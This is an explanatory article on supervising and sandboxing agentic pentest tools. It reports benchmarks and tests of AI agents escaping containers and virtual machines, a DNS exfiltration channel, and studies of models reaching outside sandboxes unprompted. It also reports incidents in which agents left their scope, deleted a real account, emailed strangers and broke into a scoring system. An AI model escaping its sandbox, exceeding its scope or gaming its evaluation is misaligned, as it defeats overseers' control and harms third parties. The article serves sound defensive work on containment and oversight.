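The most important thing to verify is where the agent can connect. In the Irregular tests, Opus 4.7's container had a direct internet connection, Mythos 5 found credentials in the exercise that gave it internet access, and the research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. A test from the agent's own container could have found the first route but not the third. The client should therefore ask the firm to try forbidden connections from every machine the agent might control, shortly before each run, and to share the results. In a test of a live system, where the agent needs some network access, the firm can try connecting to an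 address just outside the scope.

The contract should specify which firm sets each control and which firm checks it. Anthropic and Irregular could both have found an open connection, but they had a misunderstanding about the set-up and neither checked it.

The client should also read the agent's exact instructions, because it is better placed than the testers to notice that a supplier's system is missing from the exclude list or that another company has almost the same name. The instructions should cover actions as well as addresses, including whether the agent may create accounts, publish anything or contact people. AISI's agent did all three while attempting an exercise that didn't require them.

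It also helps to ask the firm to demonstrate how a run ends. The client can watch someone press the stop button, and the firm can take a practice target offline to see whether the agent halts or looks for another one. Successful past tests don't replace this demonstration, because a failure as rare as the one Irregular describes would seldom appear in a small number of runs.

The client needs access to the full transcripts and to separate network records, and the contract should state how long the firm keeps them. In August, Anthropic could find a break-in from January only because it still had the transcripts. Deleting the logs soon after the report protects the client's secrets but makes a later search impossible. The client could keep an encrypted copy itself.

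Several customers may share one faulty environment, so the firm should promise to tell all of them when any one finds a problem. The contract should also say who will contact outsiders, and how soon, if an agent reaches their systems. The firm can't rely on the victims to report it, as the two organisations that Anthropic got in touch with had noticed nothing.

If a firm has had an incident, the client should ask how many runs were affected, when each happened, who is responsible for each repair and what test the repaired control has passed. AISI's report is a reasonable example to follow. It names the AI models and gives the number of actions and the time of detection. AISI also intends to have METR review the incident independently. Irregular's statement that it has "no active issues today" includes no comparable details that a client could check.

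## Testing whether containers and virtual machines hold

The agents in Irregular's and AISI's tests reached real systems because people had left a network route open. Other researchers have tested the isolation itself. Some tell an agent to break out of a container or virtual machine, while others leave a way out and see whether the agent uses it.

### Containers with a planted fault

In March 2026, AISI and the University of Oxford released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 scenarios, each with a known fault in or around a container. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a command shell inside the container, usually with administrator rights. They told the agent to escape and read a file on the host, but didn't tell it which fault to look for. The host was a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped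 the container was still isolated from the researchers' computers.

| Layer | Scenarios | Examples of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | Exposed secrets and weak network rules in Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines |
| Runtime | 8 | Careless container settings, and flaws in the software that starts containers |
| Kernel | 6 | Flaws in the kernel that all the containers share |

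An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. The leading models did well at levels 1 and 2, which would take a professional less than half an hour. The faults at these levels include a container with full privileges, a host folder the container can write to, and access to the container-management socket. Pasquini and colleagues found all three in real pentesting agents.

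At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5. The harder scenarios require detailed knowledge of a particular flaw or a long series of steps. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of attempts.

These results were out of date within two months. The researchers tested several newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved all 18 scenarios at least once in five attempts. Longer runs may explain part of the improvement, because the newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, and success generally rose with the token limit. Now that a model has solved every scenario, the public benchmark is of little use for measuring further improvement.

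Mythos Preview still failed in 14 of its 90 attempts (about 16%). In all 14, the agent had crashed the sandbox with its own attack. An operator should therefore treat a crashed sandbox as a possible escape attempt and read the logs before restarting it. A harness that restarts the worker automatically gives the agent another try.

The researchers planted the faults, so the scores don't show how often an agent would escape from a patched and carefully configured container. But careful configuration is difficult even for specialists. While building the benchmark, they found four escape routes they hadn't intended, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine.

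Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They cite NCSC guidance that recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

### A virtual machine in three states of patching

In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes a test of an ordinary virtual machine. One of the company's researchers told GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape the virtual machine and read a file.

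The virtual machine ran on QEMU, a program that imitates a computer's hardware, and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. The host was the researcher's own development computer, which ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still receives security updates. After each attempt, the researcher updated some of the software and let the agent try again.

| State of the host | Flaws in the agent's attack | Result |
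|---|---|---|
| Kernel without the latest updates | One that had become public a few weeks earlier, with no published exploit | The host froze |
| All of Debian 12's updates | Two in a networking library: one in the public catalogue, and one that developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem | Escape |
| Newest QEMU and networking library, with unneeded features removed | Three unknown ones, and one whose fix had not reached Debian's kernel | Escape |

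Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first attempt ended in a crash. The researcher has no doubt that the agent would have corrected its attack with more time.

The agent found the flaws and wrote the attacks with very little guidance, and could keep working for about 12 hours. The researcher set the goal, asked for a log of the findings, updated the software, and restarted the computer whenever the agent froze it. The restarts helped the agent. A crash ended the attempt in SandboxEscapeBench, and would probably alert somebody on a company's server.

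The researcher also started the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine from there, expecting escape attempts to crash the virtual machine. The agent could therefore have looked up the host's settings and software versions, which an agent confined to the virtual machine would have to work out. The post doesn't say whether the agent did. It points out that someone could check a finished attack for cheating, but describes no such check.

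Some of the processor's security protections were also off. This probably made no difference, because the agent tried to exploit their absence and found the method too unreliable.

A test on one computer can show that an escape is possible, but not how often one would happen. Even the third set-up wasn't fully patched. Three of the four flaws the agent used had no fix at the time, but the fourth was in Debian's kernel and had been fixed in newer kernels, so a newer kernel would have broken that attack.

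To reduce the risk, the researcher recommends a version of Linux that gets updates quickly and virtual machine software designed for security, such as Firecracker. When the agent attacked Firecracker, it froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws already fixed in newer versions, but it didn't escape. The researcher thinks it might have escaped eventually. To limit the damage from an escape, the researcher also recommends giving the agent as few credentials, connections and features as possible, monitoring it actively, limiting its working time and starting every job in a fresh environment.

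The attacks support the advice about features. Both escapes used flaws in the library that connects the virtual machine to a network. The agent also found a flaw in QEMU's display code, but couldn't use it because the virtual machine had no display. It also tried the host's printing service, but AppArmor, a Linux tool that restricts which files each program can open, blocked access to its target file.

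Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code rates the isolation of both QEMU and Firecracker as "Excellent (with correct setup)". If other tests produce the same result as this one, Firecracker should have the higher rating.

### Complete isolation, except for DNS

Firecracker protects the host, but it doesn't restrict what the code inside can contact. AWS runs its Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that executes code for AI agents, in Firecracker virtual machines. In September 2025, BeyondTrust found that code in the service's Sandbox mode could make DNS lookups, although AWS advertised the mode as "complete isolation with no external access".

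A DNS lookup can travel to a server controlled by the domain's owner, so it can carry information out and bring some back. BeyondTrust used such lookups to send commands to the sandbox and copy out test data. An attacker would first have to get malicious code into the sandbox, for example through prompt injection, and could then take only what the sandbox's AWS role could read. But the default role in AWS's starter kit had access to every storage bucket and every stored secret in the customer's account.

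AWS reproduced the problem within days and released a fix in November, but withdrew it. In December, it decided to change its description of Sandbox mode instead. AWS said the service was working as expected because Sandbox mode needs DNS to reach Amazon's storage service. It also said that another mode offered complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

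The December change corrected the documentation but left existing sandboxes as they were. A customer who had chosen Sandbox mode for its "complete isolation" would have had to notice the new wording and switch to the other mode. As with the package service at OpenAI, the escape route was something the sandbox needed to work normally.

Operators can find out what the sandbox blocks by trying each kind of connection from inside it, including DNS, and recording what arrives at a server outside. An error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out. In BeyondTrust's first test, the connection appeared to fail, but the DNS lookup had already reached BeyondTrust's server.

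### Whether a model tries to leave

Marchand and colleagues and Trail of Bits told their agents to escape, so their results mainly show whether agents can. Some agents also try to escape without being told to. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) describes an agent at Armadin, a security start-up, that tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting a basic hacking exercise because it reasoned that the answer might be on the system behind it. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox during a partner's test, and rates the incident as low severity.

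A model's reluctance to attempt an escape can also make its score understate its ability. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. GPT-5.2 may simply have been less willing. It stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failed runs, and about 46% of all its runs contain language that resembles a refusal. Marchand and colleagues offer another explanation, that later training may have weakened the model's skills.

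Anthropic's Siren test is meant to measure a model's willingness to escape separately from its skill. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. The 26 sandboxes range from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Each has a fault that is easy to find, so a model's skill should make little difference. Something that would help with the task, such as a file or a password, is placed outside the sandbox. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never give permission to leave. A second, hardened sandbox contains any model that gets out.

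According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the test measures whether the model looks or tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use is "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow it.

| Model | Used outside files or credentials | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
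| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | Between 0.6% and 1.6% |

The middle column comes from the assessment Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That assessment used more than 1,800 scenarios. The right-hand column comes from Siren's later results on more than 1,700 scenarios, so the columns may come from different runs.

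The newest models, including Mythos 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, looked or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they usually didn't use what they found. Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% therefore doesn't mean that it stayed inside the other 97% of the time.

Mozilla says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searching Firefox for vulnerabilities, so its better behaviour is not due to being worse at finding flaws. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement in behaviour to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but that training doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's result.

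The newest models also suspected more often that they were being tested, in 43% to 67% of cases compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Anthropic doesn't know whether this suspicion makes them more careful. If it does, they may be less careful in real work. On the other hand, Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so the rates at which models left their sandboxes are not estimates of how often they would do so in normal use.

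O'Rahilly and Kaviani added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions, including one to stop and report when a task needs access the model lacks. The models then reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The newest ones did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. The researchers also tested a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox and an automatic check on each command. With all these measures, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*.

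A pentest firm should be cautious about relying on these figures. Siren's tasks are ordinary system administration, in which a stray password is clearly off limits, but a pentesting agent is often supposed to try the passwords it finds. The figures also don't apply once an intruder has a shell in the worker, because then only the strength of the sandbox matters. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents says a model's behaviour is not a security control.

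### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

"Sandbox" can mean anything from a read-only folder to a separate virtual machine. The developer georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, proposes a common way to compare them. The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers and scores the strength of each one:

- 0: there is no limit.
- 1: there is a limit, but a program in the sandbox can ignore it.
- 2: software that the program can't bypass enforces the limit, though an operator could change the settings.
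- 3: the kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies.
- 4: whatever needs protecting isn't in the sandbox at all.

Another score, from 0 to 3, shows how finely the operator can adjust each limit.

Suppose the worker in the shop test runs in a Firecracker virtual machine. Its developers have set up a network filter, but only a setting inside the worker directs traffic to it. They have also given the worker the shop logins and the model provider's key as environment variables. By comparison with the taxonomy's scores for similar products, the strengths might be:

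| Layer | In the shop test | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | A separate virtual machine | 4 |
| Resource limits | Fixed memory and processor time | 4 |
| Filesystem | None of the host's files inside | 4 |
| Network | A filter that commands can ignore | 1 |
| Credentials | Keys that any command can read | 1 |
| Control of actions | None | 0 |
| Logging | A log inside the worker, which the agent could alter | 1 |

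georgebuilds considers this the most common set-up, a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, and calls it a false sense of security. Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox addresses data theft only if the filesystem, network and credential layers all score at least 2. The operator could meet that standard by forcing all traffic through a filter outside the worker, which would score 2, and having a proxy add the credentials to outgoing requests, which would score 4.

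The data still wouldn't be entirely safe, because the filter has to allow requests to the shop. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, also gives the network layer of OpenAI's evaluation environment a score of 2, and OpenAI's agents got past it. The article points out that the taxonomy doesn't score how quickly an alert reaches a person or what happens after an escape.

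No single product does well on all seven layers, so georgebuilds recommends combining products and taking the highest score for each layer. This assumes that a weakness in one layer doesn't affect the others. But in Trail of Bits' test, the agent used flaws in the networking library to escape the virtual machine.

The taxonomy has scores for 26 products, but nearly all of them come from documentation rather than hands-on tests, according to TechRadar. Based on AWS's original description, Sandbox mode would probably have earned a 4 for the network layer even though DNS lookups could still get out. The project also includes a program that probes a running sandbox, and an operator should trust its results over a published score.

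## Permission and supervision: ARTEMIS on a university network and Cathedral at Anthropic

Testing a live network, unlike testing in a sandbox, puts other people's work at risk, so it matters who gave permission and who is watching. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually well-supervised test of AI agents and ten human professionals on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines in everyday use.

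The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Its lead agent plans the work and starts other agents for particular tasks. A separate module tries to reproduce each suspected flaw before ARTEMIS submits it.

### Permission, scope and stopping rules

The university's vulnerability disclosure policy forbids very disruptive or destructive tests and promises legal protection to researchers who follow its rules. The study ran under this policy and had approval from an ethics board. The university's IT department knew about the test, helped sort the flaws, and fixed all of them before publication.

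The scope was 12 blocks of addresses, seven of them public and five reachable only through the university's private network. Everything else was out of bounds, including the rest of the university, its suppliers and its cloud providers. The rules also prohibited service outages, lasting damage to data, account lockouts and phishing.

A member of the research team watched each agent's session live. The watchers were computer science students with some security experience, and the IT department had trained them for the job. They could stop a run by ending the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. Meanwhile, someone in the IT department watched the network's logs.

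Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the scope or do anything unsafe.

### Valid findings, false alarms and cost

The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours each but counted only the findings from the first ten hours, to match the time they had asked the professionals to spend. One version used only GPT-5. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for most of the work and switched between five models for the lead agent.

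| Tester | Submitted | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, added together | 71 | 69 | About $60, from an average US salary |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | – |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | – |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | – |

The multi-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The researchers ranked participants by a score they designed, which adds points for a flaw's severity to points for how hard it was to find and exploit. On severity alone, this version would still have come second, but behind a different person.

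The version of ARTEMIS that cost $18 an hour came seventh, and almost half of its submissions were invalid. The version that came second cost about as much per hour as a pentester earns. Both prices cover only the use of the models, not the time of the student who watched each session or the IT employee who watched the network.

False alarms were the agents' clearest weakness. Of ARTEMIS's 22 submissions, six were wrong and one was a duplicate, while the professionals made one wrong submission and one duplicate between them. In one case, ARTEMIS wrongly reported that it had logged in with a default password. The server had sent it back to the login page, but ARTEMIS took the response "200 OK", the standard code for a successful request, as proof of a login. A person using a browser would have noticed the login page at once.

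Working without a browser window sometimes helped ARTEMIS. Modern browsers refused to open the page of an old management server because its encryption was so outdated, and the professionals gave up on it. ARTEMIS told its command-line tool to ignore the problem and broke in. But 80% of the professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed.

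These results are from 2025, and the models are now several generations old. GPT-6 models have broken into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, so ARTEMIS's ranking probably understates what a pentesting agent can do now. The ranking was uncertain even then, because the study included only ten professionals, who had ten hours for a job that normally takes one to two weeks.

ARTEMIS's clean safety record is also dated, because in the summer of 2026 newer models attacked real organisations during tests by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI. However, ARTEMIS's instructions listed the permitted addresses and explicitly forbade it to touch any others, whereas the prompts in the Irregular and AISI tests contained no such limit. ARTEMIS also had thousands of permitted machines to attack, many with real flaws, and so had less reason to look elsewhere.

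### What the supervisors controlled

The student watching a session could see what the agents were doing and stop them. The paper describes no step where a person had to approve a command before it ran, and none of the lead agent's 15 tools prompts a human for permission. The student could therefore stop a long scan that was going wrong, but a command that deletes a table would finish before anyone could react.

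The paper also doesn't mention an egress filter limiting the agents to the 12 blocks of addresses. The prompt stated the scope, and ARTEMIS checked it again when it reviewed a suspected flaw, but by then an agent had already probed the machine. Between the prompt and that review, the main safeguard was the person watching the agents.

People did approve some actions, but they did so to keep the test going. The university's defences flagged some activity they would normally have blocked, and the IT staff let it through by hand. These approvals show that someone was looking at individual actions, but Lin and colleagues don't report how many actions the staff approved or whether they ever refused one.

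ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once under its lead agent, averaging just under three. Someone who does nothing else could probably follow three streams of commands, but eight would be hard, especially when a single command can start a scan of thousands of machines. The study didn't measure how much the people watching noticed, for example by having an agent make a deliberate mistake, so it doesn't show how many agents one person can supervise. The 1,200 or so agents on OpenAI's message board were far too many to supervise this way.

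No agent broke the rules, so the study can't show whether the watchers would have stopped a violation in time. It also had no unsupervised runs for comparison. The second observer in the IT department makes the reported lack of violations more believable, because the network's logs would show a stray connection even if the student had missed it in the agent's transcript.

The researchers also did not plant any traps for the agents. But one of ARTEMIS's valid findings was a file server that was open to anyone and hosted active malware, so the agents did come close to hostile material on a network its owners considered friendly.

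### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

Former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a startup that develops AI for military cyber operations. It launched in July 2026 with $160 million in funding and a valuation of $1.4 billion, according to OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026). In early October, Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems.

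Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them for what they find. The Washington Post first reported the story after seeing a draft of Cathedral's report. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises the Post's article in detail. Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. It then tried commercial products that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and its agents found a way in through them in less than 12 hours.

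The 12 hours cover the time the agents ran and exclude the failed attempts and any human preparation. Playtech.ro's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* points out that the public accounts lack the detail to show how much of the attack the agents did alone.

The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, which also held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic records of user accounts. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

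The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft describes a severe mismatch between new attack methods and the defences around some of America's most important technology. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security. Both companies have money at stake. Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for cybersecurity work, and TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* notes that the news came hours after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

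Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the findings at the Post's request. He considers the problem significant and thinks Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, but adds that the whole industry struggles with applications that connect to company systems. Researchers quoted by TRT Haber see a lapse in basic security more than a sophisticated AI attack, which seems the fairest reading. Leaked salaries and internal messages are a real breach, and messages about unreleased models could help a rival or a spy, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agents came close to accessing the models themselves.

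Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected products until their vendors confirmed the repairs, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Darin Fredde of the testing firm Ridge Security, quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, credits Anthropic for this but wants someone independent to verify that the routes are closed.

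The other disagreement is about the rules of the bounty. Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't fully follow them and didn't disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, as good practice requires. That doesn't answer the complaint, because a tester can read very little and still leave things out of the report. Neither company has published the records that would settle the matter. If Cathedral kept complete logs of its agents' commands, it could compare them with Anthropic's and show what it had accessed.

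### What authorisation means when an agent acts

The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The Act also covers damage to computers and allows some victims to sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with the aim of getting into a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

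Software can't be a defendant under either Act, so a court must consider what a person or company did, intended and knew. Someone who deliberately sends an agent into a stranger's network is in much the same position as someone who uses an ordinary hacking tool. The British wording fits this case especially well because a person who starts an agent causes a computer to perform a function.

In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords decided that permission to open some customers' accounts did not extend to other accounts of the same kind. This suggests that permission to attack one server in a pentest doesn't cover an identical one.

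The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of the American Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court ruled that this improper purpose was not enough for a conviction, because people exceed their authorised access only when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. It left open whether a written rule is enough to put something off limits or a technical barrier is needed.

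That open question matters for bug bounties, whose limits are mostly written rules. A researcher who breaks one may lose the reward and the programme's promise of legal protection, but breaking it isn't automatically a crime. Anthropic has publicly accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules, which is a much less serious accusation than illegal hacking.

In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. The department can change this policy, and the policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. The British Act had no special defence for researchers when Parliament passed it.

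The law is much less clear about an agent that leaves its scope against its operator's wishes. Because the main offences depend on intent or knowledge, an operator who set sensible limits and didn't know that the agent had crossed them should have a reasonable defence. That defence weakens if the operator saw an alert and let the agent continue. This is an interpretation of the two Acts that the courts have yet to settle. An operator who avoids a criminal conviction might still have to pay for the damage under negligence law or a contract.

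Law firms have begun to publish non-binding commentary on such cases. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* points out that Claude Mythos 5 never reached the systems that installed its malicious Python package in Irregular's test. Those systems fetched the package during normal operation. A company therefore has to consider what its agent can publish as well as control where it can connect.

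The firm also warns that the records of such an incident may belong to whoever caused it, who may have no reason to look at them. Anthropic had no reason to look until OpenAI's disclosure. A victim that doesn't know about an intrusion can't warn its customers or make a claim in time.

### Systems that belong to a supplier

Most companies keep some of their data in software that another company runs. They can log in and change the settings, but this doesn't necessarily give them the right to let someone attack the service.

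The startup Power Ventures made software that logged in to Facebook with the permission of Facebook's users. Facebook told the company to stop, but it carried on. In 2016, a US federal appeals court ruled that the users' permission was no longer enough and that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation. A client of an online payroll service is in a similar position to those users. But Facebook had explicitly refused access, so the case is less of a guide when a supplier has said nothing about testing.

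In Britain, consent must come from someone entitled to control the kind of access in question. A client can usually decide who uses its own account, but it would be hard to argue that it can also consent to an attack on the supplier's program, which may hold other customers' data. This is why the British government's guidance on penetration testing calls for the supplier's explicit consent. The supplier can give it in a contract, a published testing policy or a letter.

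Mistakes about who can consent also affect human testers. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire who were testing a county courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them, but the building belonged to the county. The two were charged with burglary, not computer crime, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

An agent is more likely to make this kind of mistake because nothing visible marks where a client's systems end. A link or a saved password can lead from the client's website to a supplier's server in one step. A vendor's check that the customer owns a domain doesn't solve this, because the customer may not control every service behind it.

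The public accounts of the Cathedral case don't name the products involved or say who ran them. If the products ran on the vendors' servers, Anthropic's bounty could cover Anthropic's accounts and data, but probably couldn't authorise attacks on the servers. According to Inc. Russia, Cathedral told the vendors about the flaws. This let them make repairs, but it isn't the same as asking their permission before the attack.

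Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding all suppliers, but a test with the same scope would have missed the route into Anthropic. A client that can't get a supplier's consent can still check its own side of the connection, such as which outside applications can read its Slack messages and whether they need to. Stamos's criticism of Anthropic concerns how it managed this kind of access.

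### How much supervision a test needs

The case for leaving agents mostly alone is their speed and coverage. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started another agent to investigate. One of the best professionals noticed a directory server worth a closer look, but moved on and never came back to it. ARTEMIS found the same kind of weakness and exploited it straight away.

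Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* gives some older results that point the same way. XBOW, an autonomous pentesting system, reached the top of the leaderboard at HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. In a hacking contest, five of the eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and only 12% of human teams solved all 20. (The two figures use different thresholds, so they don't show how much better the AI teams were.)

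If a person had to approve every command, much of this advantage would disappear, because agents could work through the night only if someone stayed awake to answer them. Criminals' agents don't wait for approval, so a test slowed by approvals may lead a client to overestimate how much time it would have to respond to an attack.

Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, proposes that agents search continuously while people confirm and extend what they find. Kaplan runs Synack, which sells this combination, and offers no measurements to support it. The proposal fits the ARTEMIS results, however, in which agents searched widely but raised many more false alarms than people did. Claude also gave real attackers false results during a hacking campaign in September 2025, sometimes inventing credentials or misidentifying data, according to Mint's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers misused Claude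 in first AI‑driven cyberattack*.

This evidence supports checking an agent's findings before anyone acts on them, which a person can do without slowing the search. It doesn't show that a person should approve the agent's actions. Kaplan counts a finding only if it produces a verifiable change, such as access to data or a new privilege. That rule can even make a test riskier, because someone has to cause the change.

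The evidence for reviewing actions before they run comes mainly from tests without that review. A person who had to approve each risky step could have blocked the AWS agent's attempt to delete a database table, Claude Opus 4.7's deletion of a real account and the AISI agent's emails to strangers. Watching the agent live, as in the ARTEMIS study, works better for mistakes that build up slowly, such as a scan overloading a server.

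People who must approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them. None of these studies compared the same agent with and without a human reviewer, so they don't show how many bad actions an approval step would catch. The sensible compromise is to ask for approval rarely. An agent can scan and read freely inside a scope that the network enforces, and the test plan can require a person's approval before the agent changes data, uses a newly found password, contacts someone or touches a system that may belong to a supplier.

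## How to run a scoped, supervised test of an agentic security tool

In this invented example, a pentest firm has bought an agentic web scanner and wants to check it in an isolated lab before using it for clients. The scanner runs on the firm's own machines. Its orchestrator holds the keys and memory, and a worker container sends requests and runs tools. The test target is a copy of the online shop from the earlier examples, filled with made-up customers.

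The firm plans two separate tests. In the human test, a tester takes the worker's place and attempts a fixed list of forbidden actions, which shows what the boundaries block regardless of how a model behaves. In the agent runs, the real agent tests the shop hundreds of times while the firm counts its mistakes. If the firm combined the tests and the agent stayed in scope, it would be unclear whether a filter had blocked the agent or the agent had never tried to leave.

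### Consent and the lab

The firm gets written consent from the vendor whose software the tester will attack, the model provider whose service the agent will send attack material through, and the hosting company that owns the server. If the vendor won't let anyone attack its licence server, the firm takes that server out of scope and records it as untested.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)*, published on 4 November 2026, has a useful list of what to record, including the authorising party, the legal basis, the time window, the addresses the agent works from, the status of each outside provider's permission, and two emergency contacts for each side. Testers must mark any item that doesn't apply as "not applicable" instead of leaving it out, so readers know it wasn't overlooked.

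The lab's only outbound connection is through a proxy that forwards requests to the model provider and adds the API key. The firm checks this from every machine in the lab, because a network diagram is weak evidence that the lab is isolated. All four break-ins described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) came from environments that Claude had been told were offline.

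The firm also registers every domain name it uses in the lab, so that if the isolation fails, a stray request reaches the firm's own server and not a stranger's server with a similar name. The list of planted flaws and the scoring program stay on a machine that the agent can't read or write to, as the Cloud Security Alliance requires. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scoring worked.

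### Boundaries and canaries

The firm draws its list of boundaries from the scanner's documentation and from known attacks on similar tools. NVIDIA's AI red team treats some controls as mandatory, including filtering outgoing traffic and blocking file writes outside the agent's workspace. The firm can't leave the rest of the list to an automated tester. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation* recommends AWS's own pentesting agent, but tells users to add several scenarios by hand, including poisoned memory and ways to bypass human approval.

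At each boundary, the firm places a canary, a harmless decoy that raises an alert when anyone touches it. One canary is a machine just outside the permitted addresses, and another stands in for the excluded payment company. Two more are a false API key in the orchestrator's settings and a file on the host that the worker has no reason to open. The firm owns all of them, so nobody is harmed if the tool touches one.

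Each canary has a different name or value in each run, so an alert identifies the run that caused it. The supervisor touches every canary before the test starts to check that it raises an alert, because a broken canary would stay silent even if the tool touched it. Even working canaries only cover the places where someone put them.

| Boundary | Check | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
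| Scope | Try to reach the two decoy machines by address, by name and through a redirect | Logs on the proxy and the decoys | No request arrives |
| Internet access | Try web requests and DNS lookups to a server the firm owns | Records on that server | Nothing arrives |
| Secrets | Search everything the worker can read | The tester's notes, and alerts from decoy keys | Only the two shop logins are there |
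| Sandbox | Look for shared folders, extra privileges and the container-management socket | The host's settings and file-access log | The decoy file stays unread and the worker can't control the host |
| Orchestrator | Send it messages from the worker as if from a user | The orchestrator's log | It rejects every message |
| Shop data | Try to delete records with the agent's login | Comparison with a saved copy of the database | Nothing changes without approval |
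| Separation of clients | Leave a marked file and a marked note, then reset the worker | Search of the new worker and the saved memory | Neither marker remains |
| Report | Put a made-up password where the agent will find it | Search of the report | The password isn't there |
| Approval | Request a risky action and leave the request unanswered | Approval record and shop log | The action never runs |
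| Stop | Press the button during a scan | Network traffic at the shop | No new actions after 5 seconds and no connections after 60 |

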